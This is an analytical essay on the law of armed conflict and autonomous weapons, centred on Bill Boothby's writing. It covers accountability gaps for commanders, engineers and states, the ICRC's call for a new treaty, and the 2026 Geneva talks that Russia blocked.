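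Commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, about them and did not take all reasonable steps to prevent or repress them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, but it still requires a crime by a subordinate, and there may be none when bad software kills civilians. Boothby thinks a commander's responsibility for a failure to take precautions would similarly depend on whether the commander knew or ought to have known that the chosen method made those precautions impossible. He expects that this would usually be the case.

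The drone incident in Oruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010 shows how much these rules leave unpunished. Investigators harshly criticised both the crew and their commanders. But if the crew honestly mistook the civilians for insurgents, they did not commit the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, and their commanders could not be responsible for a crime that nobody committed. Careless human errors therefore already fall largely outside the law of war crimes, even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

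### When a state must pay

A state may have to pay compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, which repeats a rule from the Hague Convention of 1907, a party to a war is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay for its violations "if the case so demands". Boothby thinks claimants would have to show that the attacker did not take the required precautions and that this caused their loss. Compensation is appropriate only if the state cannot restore what the claimants had before.

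The main example in Boothby's notes is the Eritrean air strikes on Mekele, in northern Ethiopia, on 5 June 1998. In 2004 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal for claims arising from the war between the two countries, found that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions. It held Eritrea liable for the resulting deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. The commission relied partly on adverse inferences, which a tribunal may draw when a party fails to produce evidence it should have produced.

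That could matter a great deal to victims of an autonomous attack, who will not have the software, the mission settings or the sensor records. A tribunal could treat a state's refusal to produce them as evidence against that state. The commission was less helpful to claimants on causation. It considered whether the wrongdoer should reasonably have foreseen the harm, so a state might argue that nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would do. Claimants could reply that launching such a system was itself a failure to take precautions.

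Boothby also limits the state's liability in a way that is open to question. The Protocol forbids making civilians the object of attack, and some would say that a state breaks this rule when its autonomous weapon attacks a civilian compound. Boothby prefers to define the object of attack as whatever the planners and commanders intended the weapon to engage, as shown by the software's design, its settings and the mission data. On this view, a recognition error does not break the rule. Victims could still argue that the state failed to take precautions, but they would then need evidence of how it prepared the mission.

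If there was no violation, the state owes nothing. Boothby says this covers mistaken attacks caused by malfunctioning equipment, and he doubts that negligently manufacturing a weapon would count as a violation. A state may still make a voluntary, or ex gratia, payment without admitting liability. The United States reportedly did so after its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999.

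Pacholska, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that military AI raises conceptual difficulties for individual responsibility but no unique ones for the responsibility of states. This is mostly right, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapon they use. But a state owes compensation only if it has committed a violation, and an autonomous weapon can make that harder to prove.

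### Turning rules into capabilities

In 2012 Boothby thought the existing rules could deal with errors in autonomous attacks, because people still planned and ordered the missions. He added that human involvement might one day be so remote from the decision to attack that nobody could sensibly hold commanders and planners accountable. He expected attention to move towards software engineers "and the robots they beget".

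*AI Warfare and the Law* (2025) discusses the responsibility of engineers but not of robots, since machines have no criminal responsibility. Van Coller (2025), in *‘AI Warfare and the Law’ by Bill Boothby*, calls the book the logical next step from Boothby's earlier ones, including *Conflict Law*. Van Coller says it has fifteen chapters and takes a mainly NATO perspective, and recommends it to practitioners but warns that newcomers may find the legal analysis hard.

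Boothby wanted to go beyond the "somewhat generalised treatment" of earlier work, including his own, so he breaks each rule of weapons law and targeting law down into the capabilities an AI system needs to comply with it. To comply with the rule on distinguishing people, the system must be able to tell combatants from civilians and from soldiers who are out of the fight. The law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, so the system must also detect when its classification is uncertain and treat the person as a civilian, which software that always returns its best guess would fail to do, even if the guess is usually right.

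A system needs different capabilities to identify different military objectives. It may recognise a tank by its shape. A bridge can be a military objective because of its location, so the system has to assess the operational context, and Boothby suggests that a human briefing before the mission might help. A hotel can be one because the enemy intends to use it as a headquarters, so the system has to assess what the enemy will do next. The system must also report its own location accurately, because the law of neutrality forbids a warring state to fire into or across neutral territory.

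This method gives a weapon reviewer something to test, which the bare requirement to "comply with distinction" does not. It is less useful for proportionality, where the required capability is making a value judgement and reviewers may disagree about what a correct answer would be. Boothby does not claim that his list is complete, and he invites corrections.

### Beyond "the commander is always responsible"

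Boothby's other main purpose is to address responsibility. He complains that conference speakers too often answer questions about it by asserting that "the commander is always responsible". He thinks this is too simple, because legal responsibility depends on identifiable people having specific duties. Commanders who did not know that using a weapon would lead to an unlawful act lack the intent or knowledge that the main war crimes require.

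Boothby therefore sets out the law that applies to everyone in the supply chain: software designers, manufacturers, buyers, testers, legal reviewers, the officials who bring a weapon into service, and its commanders and operators. According to his slides, for example, testing must be realistic, nobody may fit the system with an illegal warhead, and planners need to know the system's vulnerabilities. He also lists passing information to users as a separate role.

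To decide whether someone is to blame, Boothby asks whether the act was part of that person's duties, whether they fell below the required standard and whether a bad outcome resulted. He then considers whether they deserve blame, whether other factors were also to blame and what the primary cause was.

Suppose a reviewer approves Buchan's machine-gun vehicle for good weather only, but an official leaves this condition out of the manual. A commander sends the vehicle out in a storm, and it shoots a family. The commander had no warning, so a rule that always held commanders responsible would be unfair here. Using Boothby's questions, we can trace the error to the official, or to the testers if nobody tried the vehicle in the rain.

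Roff (2022) makes a similar proposal. She thinks a commander cannot meet the "should have known" standard when AI systems carry out various tasks within a mission. She would instead expect armed forces to train and support commanders so they can act reasonably, and would hold the people who review and validate weapons accountable for their diligence.

### When responsibility is spread over many people

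Spreading responsibility over so many people may leave nobody a court can punish. *War Torts* argues that because war crimes require wilful conduct, no one is directly liable for an autonomous weapon's independent and sometimes unpredictable actions. Prosecutors could still charge someone who programmed the weapon to commit a serious violation, or who recklessly used it in a city when it could not distinguish lawful targets. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when the weapon usually works and people launch it in good faith.

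A long supply chain could make this worse, because the designer may have met the specification, the buyer trusted the tests, and the commander trusted the legal approval. Boothby's 2012 notes cite a view from a Royal Air Force journal that designers have discharged their responsibility once the national air authority has certified the aircraft. On that view, certification would end the responsibility of the people who understand the software best.

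Boothby's scheme partly answers the objection by making these excuses harder to use, since each person has a separate duty and can't escape it by pointing to someone else's. But the legal routes his slides list are mostly outside the criminal courts: employment law, contract, negligence, product liability, service discipline and official inquiries. These can end a career or cost a company money, which may well improve how people design and test weapons. They offer much less to a bereaved family in another country, who may be unable to sue in the courts of the state that built the weapon.

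Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, denies that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, must always leave gaps in accountability. The Oruzgan case supports her in treating mistakes with and without AI together. There was no crime in that case because the law requires intent, not because of a long supply chain, since the crew and commanders were few and easy to identify. Boothby's list of duties does not change the requirement of intent.

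Boothby's scheme also holds no one responsible if everyone did their job properly and the weapon still killed civilians. Under the rules as he describes them, the victims' families would have to hope for a voluntary payment. Some writers would cover such cases with strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, but *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues for a different approach.

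## Where does technology strain the law, and can the law adapt without new treaties?

The rules on attack assume two armies whose members can find and fight each other. Much of the strain Boothby describes in *Conflict Law* arises when one side's soldiers are out of reach, when a machine does part of a soldier's work, or when the people doing that work are not soldiers.

### Attackers who cannot be hit back

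Fighters under attack from a drone cannot shoot at its crew in Nevada, but the law of armed conflict does not require a fair fight. In a war between states, the crew are combatants, and the enemy may lawfully attack them at their base or even at home, though few enemies have the means.

The strain therefore falls on the rules that protect civilians. A side that can't reach its enemy's forces has a reason to attack the enemy's civilians instead, in breach of the principle of distinction, and to hide among its own. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields, but it also says that one side's violation doesn't release the other from its duties. The drone crew must still take precautions to protect civilians the enemy is using as shields.

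The crew's safety also affects those duties. When no crew is at risk, commanders lose one of the usual reasons for not flying lower or waiting longer.

In his 2012 article Boothby suggested that depersonalisation, the removal of people from the decision to attack, may matter more than distance. Suppose a drone pilot watches a house from another continent for an hour, while a soldier releases an autonomous munition over the next valley and walks away. The soldier is much nearer but knows less about who will die. It is also harder to say afterwards what he decided, which is a problem for rules addressed to the people who decide.

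Boothby's suggestion seems right, although distance and depersonalisation are connected. A remote pilot needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and an army that keeps losing its links has a strong reason to let the weapon decide without a pilot.

### Targets chosen for their effects

In effects-based targeting, a commander starts from the result he wants, such as making a government give in, and works back to the objects whose loss would bring it about. This can reduce destruction, because disabling one control centre may shut down an air-defence network that would otherwise take a hundred bombs to stop.

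The method strains the principle of distinction because the objects that matter most to a government are often civilian, such as banks, broadcasters or the businesses of the president's friends. A military objective must offer a definite military advantage, and political pressure does not count as one. In April 1999 NATO bombed the Belgrade headquarters of Serbian state television and killed sixteen people. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought the building could be a lawful target if it was part of the military communications network, but doubted that broadcasting propaganda would be enough to make it one.

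Cyber operations make the problem worse because they can have severe effects without violence. Boothby points out in the notes to *International Manuals and International Law* (2014), the book's third chapter, that the Protocol's specific protections for civilians mostly concern "attacks", which article 49 defines as acts of violence. A state that wipes every account at an enemy bank without causing physical damage could therefore argue that it has not attacked the bank. The general duty in article 48 is broader and covers military operations.

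### Deceiving a machine

Armies may deceive each other with camouflage, decoys and false radio traffic, but Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting him to believe that the law protects someone and then betraying that belief. The usual examples are pretending to surrender or dressing as a civilian to get close enough to shoot.

Boothby examines how the rules on deception apply to cyber warfare, where disguise is routine. Malicious software often arrives in a message that looks like civilian mail. If the software only steals plans or disables a radar, the disguise isn't perfidy, because nobody is killed, hurt or captured. It is less clear whether the disguise is perfidy when the software kills someone but deceived only a computer.

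The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a restatement of the law on cyber warfare that Boothby worked on, describes such a case, in which an attacker stops an enemy commander's pacemaker with code that the device accepts as coming from a legitimate medical source. Most of the project's experts thought this was perfidy. Perfidy under article 37 requires betraying an adversary's confidence, and the other experts thought that only a human being can have such confidence.

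The same disagreement would arise if soldiers painted a red cross on an ammunition lorry to fool an autonomous weapon's recognition software and then fired on the troops behind the weapon. The minority reads the text better, since article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe", but the majority better explains the rule's purpose. An army that learns that red crosses fool its software will reprogram it to ignore them, which will put real ambulances in danger.

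### The emerging actors

Organised armed groups are the most important of the book's "emerging actors", and they fit badly into the old categories of combatant and civilian. The International Committee of the Red Cross points out in its online casebook that if everyone who is not a combatant is a civilian, the enemy in many conflicts consists entirely of civilians. Its solution is to stop counting members of an armed group as civilians if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that fighting is their regular role. It concedes that soldiers find it very hard to distinguish these members from the people around them.

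Contractors are usually civilians, even when they work beside soldiers every day. In *People and the Legal Spectrum of Conflict*, Boothby considers both contractors and mercenaries, who fight for private gain and have no right to prisoner-of-war status. The role of contractors has grown with the technology, because often only the company that builds a complicated aircraft has people who can keep it running.

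Whether a civilian loses protection from attack depends on what he does. A company employee who flies a remotely piloted aircraft and releases its missile is taking a direct part in hostilities. An employee who loads the target descriptions for an imminent autonomous mission very probably is too. An engineer who wrote the general recognition software three years earlier is closer to a munitions worker, who remains protected. The technician who repairs the aircraft between flights falls between these cases, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about him.

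Timing is a further problem because civilians lose protection only "for such time" as they take part in hostilities. Someone who hides destructive code in a power station's computers may have gone back to an ordinary job weeks before it activates. On a strict reading, the enemy could lawfully attack her only while she was planting the code, when it did not yet know the code existed. In his 2010 critique of how the Red Cross guidance treats this time limit, Boothby objected to a "revolving door" through which a civilian who fights repeatedly regains protection after each attack.

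Fighting armed groups also raises the question of how far human rights law limits a soldier's power to kill. Boothby considers the international courts' current answers impractical. In the tenth chapter, *Making Sense of the Human Rights Law/Law of Armed Conflict Conundrum* (2014), he proposes dividing subjects between the two bodies of law in "broad handfuls", so that soldiers know in advance which rules apply. The law of armed conflict would govern the conduct of hostilities and the tribunals that decide whether a captive is a prisoner of war. Human rights law alone would govern some other matters, of which policing a demonstration is an obvious candidate. Both would govern a third group, which might include the treatment of detainees. In support, he cites a 1997 decision by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which held that soldiers could attack the civilians who stormed an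 Argentine army base at La Tablada as they would attack combatants. By contrast, van Steenberghe's *The impacts of human rights law on the regulation of armed conflict* describes human rights law as both shaping the interpretation of the law of armed conflict and applying alongside it. Boothby's scheme would be easier to teach, but someone would still have to decide which rules apply to less clear cases, such as a night raid on a suspected fighter's home.

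### Changing the law without a treaty

Boothby mainly answers these pressures by arguing that the existing rules already apply. Distinction and proportionality do not depend on any particular technology, so a state cannot escape them by inventing a new weapon. States now broadly agree, and according to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), by the Essex lawyer Antonio Coco, they have confirmed this in General Assembly resolutions and in the reports of their expert group on autonomous weapons. Coco adds that the principle alone does not resolve difficulties such as software that behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings.

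New treaties could resolve some of these problems, but Boothby described treaty-making in this field as stagnant. Most of the naval treaties he lists in his third chapter date from 1856 to 1936. States never adopted the rules on air warfare that a commission of jurists drafted at The Hague in 1923.

Expert manuals have filled part of the gap. The Lieber Institute's *The Status and Influence of Expert Manuals* describes them as unofficial restatements by academics, practitioners and government lawyers, who usually take part in a personal capacity. The experts behind the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare set out to state existing law without innovating. In the rare cases where they could not agree on a compromise, they printed the majority's rule and explained the dissent in the commentary, so a military lawyer who has only hours to approve a strike still has a rule to use.

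However, a manual cannot bind anyone. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists treaties, custom and general principles as sources of law, and ranks the writings of leading experts below them as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law. Boothby places expert texts in this lower group, though he calls the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law a very important subsidiary means. The United States criticized that study in a formal letter to the Red Cross in 2006.

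Another danger is that experts will rely on one another. The Tallinn group, for example, endorsed an approach from the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on when an armed group belongs to a party to a war. If later groups cite Tallinn in turn, an opinion may begin to look like settled law even though no state has agreed to it.

Still, unofficial texts do eventually influence treaties. Boothby compares the 1923 draft with Additional Protocol I's rules on military objectives and the protection of civilians, and the resemblance is clear. But states took 54 years to adopt those rules, and in that time air forces burned down large parts of cities in Europe and Japan.

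States can act faster on their own. Boothby gives particular weight to national military manuals because they are official statements of how a state understands the law and so can contribute directly to customary law. Marsh and Glabe, two American writers he cites, urged the United States to respond to the Red Cross's publications by setting out its own position in a manual, and the Defense Department published one in 2015. Boothby also lists training, discipline, prompt investigation of suspected breaches, and prosecution. Weapon review is another such national measure.

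All of these measures are useful, and a state can adopt any of them without another country's consent. But this also lets a state interpret the law to suit itself, and its enemies may never see the orders that put that interpretation into practice.

### The Red Cross's case for new rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks that national measures and existing law are not enough. It published its fullest legal argument in October 2025 and reissued it with an executive summary in March 2026 as *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The paper defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This definition covers mines and the guns that protect warships from missiles, so it includes both automated and autonomous weapons in Boothby's sense.

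The committee starts from the fact that the user of such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Commanders must therefore judge in advance whether each strike the weapon might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it operates, and allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. So far the argument is close to Boothby's account of mission planning.

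The committee disagrees with him about what should follow. It reports that armed forces now typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a person almost always supervises. But it sees states loosening those limits while they develop swarms and start using AI in targeting. Because the limits are largely a matter of practice, they could disappear without any state openly breaking a rule.

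It therefore wants a treaty that bans weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, including some that continue to learn after activation, and weapons designed or used to target people directly. For everything else, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation, and would confine use to places without civilians. A person would have to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and switch it off.

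The ban on targeting people is the boldest of these proposals. In 2012 Boothby ruled out autonomous attacks on people only "for the time being", but the committee would ban them permanently. It argues that a person's legal status can change in the moments before a strike, for instance if they surrender. This is a strong argument against today's weapons, though it would be weaker if a future weapon could reliably recognise surrender. The committee also has ethical objections to such weapons, which it sets aside in this paper.

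Conflict Law supports its case with history. States first restricted anti-personnel mines, then banned them when the restrictions proved inadequate. They banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, before either was in wide use. The laser ban shows that states can regulate a weapon early, but it is an easy precedent because armies gave up little by accepting it, whereas many now regard autonomy as essential.

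The proposals also leave out software that only recommends targets to people. Programs such as Israel's Lavender would therefore still be governed only by existing law, although they raise many of the same worries about human judgement.

### What happened in Geneva

The states' expert group, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had until 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. By May 2025, as Coco recounts, it had drafted bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and weapons whose effects the operator cannot anticipate or control as the law requires. The draft would regulate the rest. The first two bans repeat existing weapons law, and the third arguably does too.

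The decision was up to the Convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Beforehand, 50 states led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The United States largely preferred to leave controls to individual states. Britain, whose reading of the law Boothby generally follows, did not back the Irish statement.

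The Convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate" after an all-night session that ended on 21 November. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be binding.

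The new talks may run until 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement", but also reports campaigners' complaints that the mandate was watered down. The campaigners seem more accurate, since the UN Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

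More than 100 states had pushed for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The report also repeats the Guardian's statement that the Convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is fair if one excludes a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### Is a treaty worth having?

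The best argument for a treaty is that the present rules leave each attacker to judge its own compliance, usually in secret. Outsiders can rarely tell whether planners had adequate grounds to expect no civilians to be present. A rule against targeting people, or a limit on how long a weapon may search, would be much easier to teach and apply. A treaty could also settle whether the law requires a human to make the final judgement, which lawyers have debated for years without agreeing.

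Time matters as well. Once armies have bought these weapons and planned around them, they will be far less willing to give them up.

However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states with the most advanced weapons are among the least willing to join. Supporters of a new treaty could leave the Geneva forum and write their own, as other coalitions did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that governments may abandon such commitments when they fear invasion.

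Compliance with a ban would also be hard to check, because the same aircraft may wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that inspectors cannot see from outside. A broad ban might also prohibit a weapon that would have killed fewer civilians than the bomb used in its place.

A weak treaty could do harm. If states banned only what is already unlawful, their lawyers might later argue that everything else is permitted. The consensus rule makes this a real possibility for any agreement that emerges from the talks in 2028.

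Boothby said in 2025 that expecting new law soon was probably unrealistic, and the November conference supports his prediction. But a correct prediction about what states will do does not show that the existing rules are sufficient. A careful planner who followed Boothby's own reading of article 57 would adopt most of the limits the committee wants on area, duration and supervision. A treaty would matter most for planners who are careless or whose governments read article 57 differently. Without a treaty, customary law will develop largely from what the states that use these weapons do and say, and several of those states have just refused to negotiate.
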